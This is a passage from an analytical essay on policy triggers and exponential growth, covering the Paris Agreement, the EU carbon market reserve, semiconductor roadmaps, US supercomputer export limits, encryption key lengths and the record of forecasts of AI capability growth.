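The 2015 Paris Agreement adopted the schedule without the binding limits. Every five years, each country submits a climate plan that is supposed to be more ambitious than its last. Two years before each round is due, governments review their collective progress. Each country sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it.

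Most countries missed the February 2025 deadline for their third round of plans under the Paris Agreement. Later that year, the UN Environment Programme estimated that existing policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century, and that fully implementing the plans would reduce this to 2.3–2.5°C. When governments adopted the agreement, projections were 3–3.5°C. Some of that improvement comes from cheaper solar panels and batteries, and nobody can say precisely how much the agreement's five-year cycle added. The cycle has kept governments producing plans, but nothing happens automatically if emissions exceed them. The United States left the agreement for the second time in January 2026.

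The European Union's carbon market has a true policy trigger, the market stability reserve. Power stations and factories must hold an allowance for each tonne they emit, and the EU limits the number of allowances. After the 2008 recession, factories produced less and unused allowances piled up. By 2013 the surplus was about two billion allowances, and the price had fallen below €5. The EU agreed to create the reserve as a remedy in 2015, and the reserve began operating in 2019.

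Each year the European Commission publishes the number of allowances in circulation at the end of the previous year. If there are more than 833 million, it holds some back from auctions over the 12 months from September and puts them in a reserve. When the number is well above 833 million, it holds back 24% of the allowances in circulation. If there are fewer than 400 million, it releases 100 million from the reserve. Since 2023, the EU has also cancelled allowances in the reserve above a certain limit.

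The surplus had fallen to about 1.1 billion allowances by the end of 2024. In January 2023 the EU cancelled about 2.5 billion allowances, nearly two years' worth of the emissions the market covers. When the pandemic closed factories in 2020, the price fell from about €25 to €15 but recovered within months, whereas after 2008 it had stayed low for years. The reserve probably helped, since traders knew it would absorb part of any new surplus. They also expected the EU to adopt a stricter 2030 target, so the reserve doesn't fully explain the recovery.

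The rule is slow because cuts to auctions take effect between eight and 20 months after the date of the count. Its threshold is also fixed, so a surplus of 833 million allowances becomes a larger share of the market as the EU issues fewer each year. Companies can also anticipate the rule. Reyer Gerlagh, Roweno Heijmans and Knut Einar Rosendahl showed in 2021 that a policy expected to reduce emissions in later years can increase total emissions, because companies that expect to need fewer allowances later save fewer now. The surplus then shrinks, and the EU cancels fewer allowances.

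In 2022 the Commission proposed selling allowances from the reserve to raise €20 billion towards replacing Russian gas. Governments and the European Parliament left the reserve alone and raised the money from other allowances, including some due for auction in later years.

### Who pays

Many economists would say that the main cause of delay is free riding, which none of this addresses. Suppose that cutting a tonne of emissions costs €50 and prevents €200 of harm worldwide. A country that suffers 2% of the harm gains €4 from its own cut, so it does better by leaving the effort to others. This can delay action even when everyone fully understands the growth curve, and a trigger doesn't change the cost of the cut or the country's share of the benefit.

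The ozone treaty did change them by restricting trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that had not joined. From 1990, its fund paid developing countries' extra costs. The US government had also calculated that protecting the ozone layer would be worthwhile for Americans even if the United States acted alone. The Paris Agreement has no comparable trade measures. The EU began charging for the carbon in some imports in 2026, partly so that its own industries would not lose business to countries with weaker rules.

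Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argued in 2020 that free riding gets too much of the blame, and that the main conflict is within countries, between those who would lose from climate policy and those who would gain. The EU and Japan ratified the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, in 2002, a year after the United States rejected it. If governments were mainly worried about free riders, they should have abandoned the treaty at that point. This is evidence against the simplest version of the free-riding theory, although countries that ratified could still choose easy targets, and Canada later withdrew.

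Both accounts fit the recent slowdown in emissions. The Global Carbon Project finds that solar and wind power and electric vehicles now meet two-thirds of the growth in energy demand, and that half the emissions they avoid are in China. A country that installs cheap panels to save money or import less fuel does not need to trust its neighbours, and creates new industries that benefit from the policy. The growth that forecasters missed may have weakened opposition to climate policy more than any scheduled review did.

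An automatic rule can still fail if the people who pay have not accepted it. France's carbon tax on fuel was due to rise every year under a schedule already in law, with an increase from €44.60 a tonne in 2018 to €55 in 2019. In November 2018, protesters known as the *gilets jaunes* (yellow vests) began blocking roads across the country. Many of them lived outside the big cities and depended on their cars. The government cancelled the increase within three weeks, and in 2025 the tax was still €44.60.

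## The Moore's law record: chip roadmaps, export limits and encryption keys

The growth of computing power surprised hardly anyone because the industry had announced it in advance, whereas solar power grew faster than planners expected. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, observed that the number of components on a chip had been doubling about every year, and predicted another decade of the same. In 1975 he revised the doubling time to two years. This prediction, which became known as Moore's law, held for decades. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971 and Apple's M1 Max had 57 billion in 2021, or about one doubling every two years.

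Chipmakers turned Moore's law into a schedule, US export officials kept revising a numerical limit to catch up with it, and cryptographers tried to choose keys long enough to stay secure as computers got faster.

### The industry's roadmap

A new generation of chips needs new lithography machines, chemicals and test equipment at the same time. Different companies make them, each takes years to develop, and a supplier that is ready early has nobody to sell to. In 1992 the US Semiconductor Industry Association therefore began a shared roadmap. Its counterparts in Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined in 1998, and the roadmap became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS).

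Each edition of the chip roadmap covered about the next 15 years. Its tables listed, year by year, how small the features on a chip would have to be and what each manufacturing step would have to achieve. Colours showed whether anyone knew how to meet each requirement, with red meaning that no manufacturable solution was known. Suppliers and research funders could see from a red entry eight years ahead what was missing and how much time they had to find it.

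Part of the regularity of Moore's law came from the industry's roadmap, and Moore came to describe the law as a self-fulfilling prophecy. Suppliers developed equipment for the roadmap's dates because they expected customers to want it then, and chipmakers tried to beat those dates because they assumed their rivals would meet them. In the 1994 edition, chips with 130-nanometre features were due in 2004, but manufacturers delivered them in 2001.

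Planning could not overcome every physical limit. The 2001 roadmap projected that processors would run at nearly 29 gigahertz by 2016, but heat kept most of them near 4 gigahertz. Around 2000, the industry also expected to use extreme ultraviolet lithography within the decade, but volume production with it began only around 2019.

By then the roadmap had ended. Leading-edge factories had become so expensive that only four companies still built them in 2016, down from about twenty in the early 2000s. Those four could deal with their suppliers directly. The last edition came out that July, and the engineering association IEEE started a broader successor.

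The roadmap's dated targets coordinated chip companies and brought investment forward, but every participant expected to profit from meeting the targets and to lose sales by missing them. The roadmap is therefore weak evidence that a company would meet a deadline for a safeguard it would rather postpone.

### A limit that had to keep moving

The same trend was a problem for US export officials. Powerful computers help design nuclear weapons, submarines and aircraft, so exporters needed a licence to sell them to certain countries. The rules measured a computer's speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and, from 1996, sorted countries into four tiers. According to the Arms Control Association, the rules ranged from simple record-keeping for most US allies to a virtual embargo on countries such as Iran and Iraq. The main dispute was over Tier 3, which covered about 50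 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel.

Johnson (1998) told Congress in *Changes in Controls Applied to the Export of High Performance Computers* that the limit was 195 MTOPS in 1993. It rose to 1,500 in February 1994. In January 1996 the government set separate Tier 3 limits of 7,000 for civilian buyers and 2,000 for military ones, then merged them in August 2000.

How long each increase should have lasted depends on how fast computers were improving. *Statutory Reporting Requirements for Computers Not Fully Addressed* (1999), by Congress's audit agency, now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), lists manufacturers' figures for October 1999 and forecasts for July 2000. An eight-processor Intel server was forecast to rise from 8,983 to 12,251 MTOPS, a doubling time of about 20 months. Motorola's desktop processor was forecast to rise from 2,469 to 4,630, a doubling time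 of about ten months. The table shows how long a computer at the old limit would have taken to reach the new one at each rate.

| Civilian limit (MTOPS) | Start | Growth covered, 20-month doubling | Growth covered, 10-month doubling | Actual time until the next change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | February 1994 | 59 months | 29 months | 23 months |
| 7,000 | January 1996 | 44 months | 22 months | 42 months |
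| 12,300 | August 1999 | 16 months | 8 months | 6 months |
| 20,000 | February 2000 | 14 months | 7 months | 7 months |
| 28,000 | August 2000 | 10 months | 5 months | 5 months |
| 85,000 | January 2001 | 32 months | 16 months | 12 months |
| 190,000 | January 2002 | 23 months | 12 months | 51 months |

Both rates come from 1999 and 2000, so they are less reliable for the first and last rows. In the middle rows, officials raised the limit about as fast as the fastest-growing products improved, and each increase kept the limit current for only months. Over the eight years the limit rose nearly a thousandfold, doubling about every ten months. If it had doubled every two years, as transistor counts did, it would have risen 16-fold.

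### The waiting period and the desktop supercomputer

Congress tightened the rules in November 1997, after companies had sold several powerful computers to Russia and China without licences, including some that went illegally to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. Exporters had to notify the government before shipping any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a Tier 3 country, and agencies had ten days to object. The president could raise this threshold only by sending Congress a justification and then waiting 180 days.

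The wait did not apply to the civilian licence limit, but it delayed the military limit because officials tied that limit to the notice level. Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999), the civilian limit rose on 3 August 1999, while the military limit and the notice level stayed at 2,000 until 23 January 2000 and then rose to 6,500.

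Apple launched the Power Mac G4 in between. Its Motorola processor exceeded the 2,000 MTOPS limit, as did AMD's new Athlon. Apple advertised the G4 as a weapon the Pentagon wanted to keep out of the wrong hands. According to Pessimists Archive's *This week the Macintosh turned 40*, the ad ended by calling Pentium PCs "harmless". Intel's fastest desktop Pentium was below the limit, at 1,710 MTOPS.

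The export rule for the Power Mac G4 was milder than the ban described in Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban*. Civilian buyers in Tier 3 countries could get a G4 without a licence if the exporter gave notice and no agency objected. Only military buyers always needed a licence. The government had already decided that the threshold of 2,000 was too low, but the 180-day wait kept it in force. At the growth rate of Motorola's processors, desktop computers would have passed even the new threshold of 6,500 by about the end of 2000.

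Congress later cut the waiting period for new notice levels to 60 days. President Clinton had announced a level of 28,000 in August 2000, under the old waiting period, and it took effect on 28 February 2001. By then he had also announced a level of 85,000 under the shorter one. *High Performance Computers* (2002), a Commerce Department report, dates the 85,000 level from 20 March, so the 28,000 level lasted 20 days.

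### How officials chose the numbers

Officials looked for the fastest computers that would soon be too common to control, and set the export limit just above them. In August 2000 their benchmark was a 26,000-MTOPS machine that manufacturers expected to sell widely in early 2001. They set the limit at 28,000 MTOPS, a margin that covers one or two months of growth in computing speed.

The law also required the president to consider what other countries' armed forces could do with the computers newly released from control. GAO's *System for Controlling Exports of High Performance Computing Is Ineffective* (2000) found that the August 2000 justification discussed 22 military applications, although a government-sponsored study had identified 172 that ran on computers below the new limit. The justification did not assess how any of them would affect US security. Nobody had worked out the level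 at which harm began, so the limit was based on what computers were on the market.

The Commerce Department replied that computers were not a choke point for military production and that export controls were pointless if buyers could get the same machines elsewhere. The second argument holds when foreign suppliers exist, but GAO found that American companies and their subsidiaries dominated the market for the more powerful machines.

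Officials also relied on the industry's forecasts. Johnson (2000), in *Export Controls*, told the Senate that officials had relaxed the limits based on what manufacturers said they would mass-produce next, without waiting for actual sales. When President Bush raised the limit to 190,000 in January 2002, the administration had named ten companies that it said would be making servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors early that year. But GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that auditors contacted all ten and found only Unisys making them. Senior Commerce officials said they lacked the resources for an independent assessment.

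The forecasts here came from an industry that wanted a higher limit, and they were too high, whereas people in the experiments on exponential growth mostly guessed too low. The limit also rose because the benchmark became a bigger machine. The 1999 civilian limit roughly matched an eight-processor server and the 2002 limit a 32-processor one, and the added processors account for about half of the four doublings between the two limits.

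MTOPS was also a flawed measure, because it depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and ignored how fast the computer could fetch data from memory. Buyers could also link ordinary uncontrolled computers into clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit in 2000. GAO therefore called the whole system "ineffective". The State Department later argued that clusters made control impossible, but a Defense Department analysis concluded that they did not match a single powerful machine. GAO cited clusters in 2000 as proof that the controls had failed, then in 2002 cited the difficulty of running them as a reason not to raise the limit. Clusters probably weakened the controls without making them worthless.

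The effect of the controls is hard to judge. In the 2001 financial year, the Commerce Department approved 32 licences for these computers and refused one, though some buyers may never have applied. American officials were supposed to check on exported machines, but the Chinese government decided when they could visit, and by 2002 they still had more than 700 checks to do.

The State Department worried that if the United States raised the limit alone, it would be harder to reach agreement with the other 32 countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a forum on exports with military uses. But the forum revised its list that December, and a year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) put the same figure of 190,000 into the general US rules.

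In 2002 the Commerce Department said that replacing MTOPS would take a change in the law. The government switched to a new measure, adjusted peak performance, in April 2006, more than five years after GAO had reported that experts considered the old one invalid. The new measure counts high-precision calculations per second and multiplies them by 0.9 for vector processors, which specialise in scientific work, and by 0.3 for others. The first limit was 0.75 trillion weighted calculations per second, or 2.5 trillion unweighted for a computer with ordinary processors. The weighting counted mass-market chips' calculations for less, but governments still had to keep raising the limit, which reached 29 trillion by 2018.

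### From MTOPS to training compute

Compute thresholds for AI, now mostly at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations, share several of these weaknesses. They too use computing as a proxy for danger, technical change can break the link between the two, and officials depend on companies for much of what they know. A limit that nobody updates can also end up covering far more than intended. The limit for embargoed countries was still 6 MTOPS in 2001, although a desktop Pentium from 1999 was 285 times as fast, so a control meant for powerful computers applied to practically all computers.

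But MTOPS measured the speed of a product that companies sold in large numbers, whereas an AI threshold counts all the operations in one training run. A computer at the 2002 limit would need about 17 million years to perform 10²⁶ operations. Few developers can afford such a run, and they plan it in advance, so AI regulators are less likely to regulate home computers by accident. Foreign supply also matters less. An export control fails if the buyer can get the product elsewhere, but testing a model for dangerous abilities can be worthwhile even if a competitor has a similar model.

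MTOPS limits had to rise as computers improved, so a slow procedure left them too strict for a while. Delay has the opposite effect on AI thresholds, which have to fall as training methods improve. If lawmakers are slow to lower them, dangerous models will fall outside the rule. Lawmakers may also face pressure to raise the thresholds, as export officials did, once cheaper computing brings more companies above them.

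### Keys that had to outlast Moore's law

Cryptographers can build in a safety margin more easily than export officials could. Each extra bit in a key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, so one bit offsets one doubling of computing power.

The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977, used a 56-bit key, which allows about 72 quadrillion possible keys. That year the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman warned that a $20 million machine with a million special chips could try them all in about a day. The government's standards bureau, now called NIST, thought such a machine was much further off. In 1993 Michael Wiener published a design for a $1 million machine that would find a key in 3.5 hours on average. The government still renewed the standard that year, for the third time.

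In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found a DES key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. It tested about 90 billion keys a second, only about seven times as many per dollar as Diffie and Hellman had expected 21 years earlier. Their cost estimate had clearly been too optimistic, but when computing costs fall exponentially, even a large underestimate postpones the problem relatively little. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, a machine that costs a thousand times more than estimated will reach the estimated price in 15 years.

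NIST began looking for a replacement for the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in January 1997, before the machine that publicly broke DES existed. It adopted the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), with keys of at least 128 bits, in November 2001 and withdrew DES in May 2005. The change took more than eight years, so NIST would have had to start by early 1990 to finish before the public break.

Secrecy requires a longer margin still, because an attacker can record a message now and decrypt it later. The number of spare bits a key needs is

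(years to migrate + years the data must stay secret) ÷ doubling time in years

An eight-year migration followed by 20 years of secrecy requires 19 extra bits if computing power doubles every 18 months. In 1996 a group of cryptographers including Diffie and Wiener did a similar calculation. They recommended at least 75 bits for data that needed protection then and 90 bits for new systems that had to protect data for 20 years.

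NIST later began announcing retirement dates well in advance. In 2005 it set retirement dates of 2010 for 1,024-bit keys and 2030 for 2,048-bit keys in RSA, a widely used system that relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. It then let people go on signing with the shorter keys until the end of 2013, because many were not ready. Browser makers and the companies that issue website certificates enforced the later date. The largest RSA key publicly factored by then had 768 bits, so even with the delay the change came before a public break, unlike the move away from DES.

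A retirement date works as a policy trigger based on the calendar. Nobody can dispute whether the date has arrived, and everyone knows years ahead when they will have to act. But whoever sets the date has to predict how fast attacks will improve.

### When a discovery overtakes the schedule

Steady hardware growth is fairly easy to allow for, but a mathematical shortcut can remove many bits of security at once. A shortcut that cut the computation needed for an attack by a factor of a million would remove 20 bits, as much as 30 years of hardware growth at an 18-month doubling time.

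Governments were already preparing for one such shortcut, which would let a large quantum computer break RSA and another common system, elliptic-curve cryptography. In 2024, NIST published the first standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that an executive order of June 2026 gave US agencies until 2035 to finish switching, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems.

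AI then found weaknesses without a quantum computer. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and on a reduced version of AES. Neither attack affected systems in use. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA), which oversees the security of the US government's most sensitive networks, told the operators of those networks to "immediately accelerate" the switch. It cited discoveries by AI companies that affected some cryptography in current use (NSA, 2026). *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) notes that the agency's schedule already had a deadline on 1 January.

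Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said each had found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They moved up their own migration from "several years out" to the first half of 2027, about three to eight years ahead of the deadlines for government agencies.

Outsiders cannot calculate how much the discoveries have shortened the schedule, because the two companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. US agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, was more alarmed. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) quotes his advice to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk. The NSA, however, suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that cannot switch yet, so it presumably thinks longer RSA keys still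 help.

The schedule was still useful even though it had been overtaken. It was written for quantum computers that do not yet exist, but because of it there were already standards to switch to and migrations to speed up. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quoted in July, argued that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at codebreaking.

Some systems cannot take advantage of this. The NSA warns that cryptography built into hardware may be impossible to update, and that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. The replacement algorithms may also prove weaker than expected. Days before the NSA's advice, Anthropic published theoretical attacks that it said "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices", the mathematics behind NIST's main post-quantum standards. The December discoveries are unrelated and leave those standards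 intact. But the NSA also wants new equipment to have spare memory and processing power so owners can change algorithms again.

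## The forecasting record on AI progress

The retirement dates for encryption keys worked as long as attacks improved at a predictable rate. Rules for AI need a similar prediction, because whoever sets a threshold has to assume how fast models will improve. People have forecast AI progress a year ahead with some success, but progress has sped up since 2024, and most experts whose forecasts can now be checked expected slower progress.

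### Three measures of progress

The best public models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours in November 2026, on a new and harder set of tasks. That is nearly five doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months, a little slower than the current rate of one every 3.6 months (about 110 days) that Kinniment and colleagues found. Doubling used to take longer. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gave doubling times of about 210 days for the long-run trend, 185 for 2024 and 135 for 2025 up to then.

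*WeirdML Time Horizons* reports growth similar to METR's on a separate benchmark. The horizon rises from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, doubling every 4.8 months. The horizon lengths differ much more than the growth rates, with Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours on METR's tasks.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale. Each model's score uses at least four benchmarks from a pool of more than three dozen. The highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI found a rise of only six points a year for models without reasoning. By November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 held the record at 174. At 14 points a year from the first reasoning model's score of 137, the record would have been about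 167, so it was about half a year ahead of that trend.

The index rises in a straight line while time horizons grow exponentially, although both describe many of the same models. These trends are compatible because an index point is an arbitrary unit and may correspond to a fixed multiple of task length. The shape of a curve alone therefore can't show whether progress is "really" linear or exponential.

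The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) is closer to ordinary paid work. It consists of 240 freelance projects, in fields such as architecture and video, that took professionals about 29 hours on average. Human judges decide whether the AI's version is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5, a model roughly six weeks older. The score has risen 16-fold in about a year and can rise at most another 2.4-fold before reaching 100%, so a trigger tied to this index would soon need a new measure.

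### Why measurement is getting harder

METR's tasks also quickly become too easy to measure new models. Most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people eight hours or less, and an expanded set released in January 2026 was nearly saturated within a month, according to METR (2026). If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a set whose longest tasks are four times the current horizon lasts about seven months.

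Long tasks are also expensive to calibrate. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work and could easily cost more than $1 million. For the January set, METR (2026) timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the human times in the November set are estimates too.

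With so few hard tasks left, small choices in the analysis matter more. When METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake, the estimated horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of older models changed less. The choice of tasks also affects the estimated growth rate: using the January set reduced METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from about 165 days to 131. An earlier check by ErnestScribbler varied the human times but not the tasks, and found the doubling time stable.

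Work that requires judgement is harder still to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations for its researchers, who found none of them useful. Even so, the best models had improved over the past year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar". These ratings give forecasters no number to extrapolate, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

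Performance on companies' own work is also much lower than on benchmarks. Naam estimates that the time horizon for real tasks at an 80% success rate is about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine minutes inside Google. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October than benchmark trends implied. Results on the Remote Labor Index, however, suggest rapid progress on long and messy projects.

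Both findings can be right, because 80% is a demanding standard. If 15% of the tasks are impossible, a model must complete 94% of the others to reach it, and a few failures on short tasks can reduce the horizon to minutes. Length is also a poor guide to which tasks a model can do. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A trigger therefore needs to test for the particular ability that could cause harm, and for the level of reliability that the harm would require. A low success rate may be enough for a hacker, who can try an attack many times, but a company that lets AI run its accounts needs a high one.

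### How the forecasts turned out

Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. The combined forecast that year gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2061. The date was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents and followed the release of ChatGPT. For automating every occupation instead of every task, the 2023 date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 69-year gap suggests that respondents did not have a consistent model of progress.

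None of those dates has arrived, but the researchers also made forecasts about narrower tasks. The table compares some of these forecasts with later ones made using other methods.

| Forecast | Made | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers: AI matches the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2016 | About 2050 | 2025 |
| AI researchers: AI writes a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2016 | About 2026 | By 2023 |
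| AI researchers: a robot folds laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2016 | About 2022 | Not by 2022 |
| Superforecasters: AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2022 | 2.3% chance | Gold-level score, July 2025 |
| AI experts: the same question | 2022 | 8.6% chance | Gold-level score, July 2025 |
| Seven-month doubling: time horizon in November 2026 | March 2025 | 7 hours | Up to 27 hours |
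| Four-month doubling: time horizon in November 2026 | March 2025 | 32 hours | Up to 27 hours |
| Cotra: time horizon at the end of 2026 | January 2026 | 24 hours | Up to 27 hours by November |

The researchers greatly underestimated AI progress in mathematics but overestimated it in folding laundry. They may have judged how hard a task would be for a machine by how hard it is for people, who find folding a shirt easy.

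The Olympiad forecasts come from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting contests). The institute's follow-up, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), examined the forecasts for the Olympiad and for scores on three AI benchmarks. On average, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes a 9.7% chance and the experts 24.6%. A good general forecasting record evidently did not help much with AI. But all four results came from the same wave of progress, so this is closer to one large mistake than to four independent ones.

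In 2025 the institute started a panel of more than 300 experts who answer new questions regularly. In an early round, the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a handful of famous math problems with a $1 million reward. OpenAI's agents solved one in September 2026, as Live Science (2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* This again suggests that the experts expected slower progress, though one early success does not refute a 60% forecast. A panel can at least revise its forecasts sooner than a survey held every few years.

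Extending recent trends worked better, provided that forecasters chose the right trend. In March 2025 they could extend METR's long-run doubling time of seven months or the faster rate of about four months seen since 2024. The slower rate gives a time horizon of about seven hours for November 2026, and the faster rate gives 32 hours. The horizon reached 27 hours that month, 13 months earlier than somebody planning with the slower rate would have expected.

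Starting again from newer data reduced the error. In January 2026 the best measured model had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra forecast 24 hours because growth might have sped up, and gave a 60% chance of a result between 15 and 40 hours. By March she thought 24 hours was much too conservative, but the figure measured in November was close to her forecast. In an informal poll of METR staff, the average respondent gave a 68% chance that the horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026 and a 29% chance that it would pass 32. The result so far fits those odds well, although METR has since changed its tasks.

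Some forecasters overestimated the pace of AI progress. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5 fell far short of that. *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI soon automates AI research, had models scoring 85% on a standard programming test by the end of that August. A commenter in tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, pointed out that the best score was about 75%. A year later, some of these forecasters had underestimated progress. Greenblatt expected AI to speed up AI progress by only 15–30% in 2026, but METR's estimate for Anthropic that autumn was far higher.

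The best approach on this record is to extend the recent trend by about a year, allow for some acceleration, and update the forecast when new data arrive. But the evidence comes mainly from one measure of tasks with checkable answers, and covers a period when growth sped up, which favours anyone who guessed high.

### How smooth is progress?

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, Dario Amodei argued that public opinion swings between announcing that AI has hit a wall and getting excited about the latest breakthrough, while capabilities rise smoothly underneath. He told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — “We are near the end of the exponential”*, that the technology had advanced roughly as he expected, with "plus or minus a year or two here and there". (By the end of the exponential he meant AI that matches human experts in most fields, rather than a slowdown.)

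The measurements support him on the main point, since they show nothing like the repeated collapses that commentators have announced. But an error of a year or two is large for anyone setting a trigger. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a one-year error means being wrong by a factor of 10, and a two-year error by a factor of 100. A trend can look smooth on a ten-year chart and still be too uncertain for a rule with a lead time of 18 months.

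The growth rate has also increased. Epoch AI estimates that the record score on its index rose by about eight points a year before April 2024 and 15 a year afterwards, though it warns that its estimates for models before 2023 are very uncertain. Progress on METR's measure sped up by 40% in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincide with the rise of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success.

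In another analysis, Epoch AI found acceleration on three of four measures, all three concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields automatically, which makes reinforcement learning easier, so the speed-up may be smaller elsewhere. Epoch AI found no clear change on the fourth measure, WeirdML, but a change would have been hard to detect with only about a year of earlier data.

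Part of the apparent acceleration in time horizons could arise because equal increases in horizon don't always reflect equal increases in difficulty, as *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* describes. Between 2023 and early 2025, the best models' horizons passed through the range from two to 30 minutes, where longer tasks are hardly harder for AI. This unevenness cannot explain the growth since March 2025, when the best horizon was already about an hour.

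The strongest evidence of recent acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which used Anthropic's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. AI's contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the increase. METR's team had not expected such a large effect.

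Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of it has several plausible interpretations. The public data are also ambiguous, since one can argue from public models alone that progress jumped once, when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos in April 2026, and otherwise continued at the same rate. Mowshowitz thinks the scores of newer internal models rule this out. A single jump would make a policy trigger go off a fixed number of months early, because the quantity it tracks would be higher but still growing at the old rate. If growth has accelerated instead, the doubling time is shorter and the threshold is in the wrong place. A regulator who sees only released models may not learn which of these happened until it is too late to adjust the rule.

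Single skills can also jump while the average rises steadily. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI found that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic withheld from general release, was about seven months ahead of trend at exploiting software flaws. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. A month later, *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a spike in disclosed flaws after Mythos, a sign that AI was finding them at scale. The increase may also reflect more people searching, since Anthropic had given Mythos to selected organisations to look for flaws.

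A seven-month jump uses up more than a third of an 18-month lead time. A rule tied to a general index could easily miss a jump in one skill, because it would barely move an average of many tests. A rule for cyberattacks therefore needs its own test and a margin for jumps, even if the general trend is smooth. Progress at the frontier can also pause. GPT-4 stayed at the top of Epoch's index longer than any other model has, and someone judging progress during that time might have concluded that it had stopped.

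### Could growth level off?

One reason to expect a slowdown is that companies can shift only so much compute into reinforcement learning. A company that uses 1% of its training compute for it can increase that amount 50-fold by moving compute from other uses. Once the share reaches half, further growth depends mainly on buying more chips, which is slower and more expensive. If this is right, the fast growth since 2024 is a temporary catch-up, and doubling times should lengthen again in 2026 or 2027, though they had not by November 2026.

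AI could postpone the slowdown by helping with research, but researchers also need compute for experiments. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that a doubling in the pace of progress already refutes the strongest claims that compute will hold research back. Compute could still become the constraint later. Some improvements may also appear only in larger training runs, and extra researchers, human or AI, could not find those without more chips.

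AI capabilities may level off, which is a reason to tie rules to measured capabilities rather than dates. If growth stops below the threshold, a capability rule never takes effect, and the only burden is testing and preparation. A rule that requires safeguards by 2028 takes effect regardless of what models can do by then. However, safeguards are just as necessary if growth levels off above the threshold for harm.

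### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI capabilities may improve quickly but argue that their effects will arrive slowly. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) separates progress in AI methods from the development of useful products and from adoption by people and organisations, and each stage takes time. Factory owners needed decades to benefit fully from electric motors because they had to reorganise their buildings and their workers' jobs. Organisations have further reasons to wait where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, and regulators often require them to.

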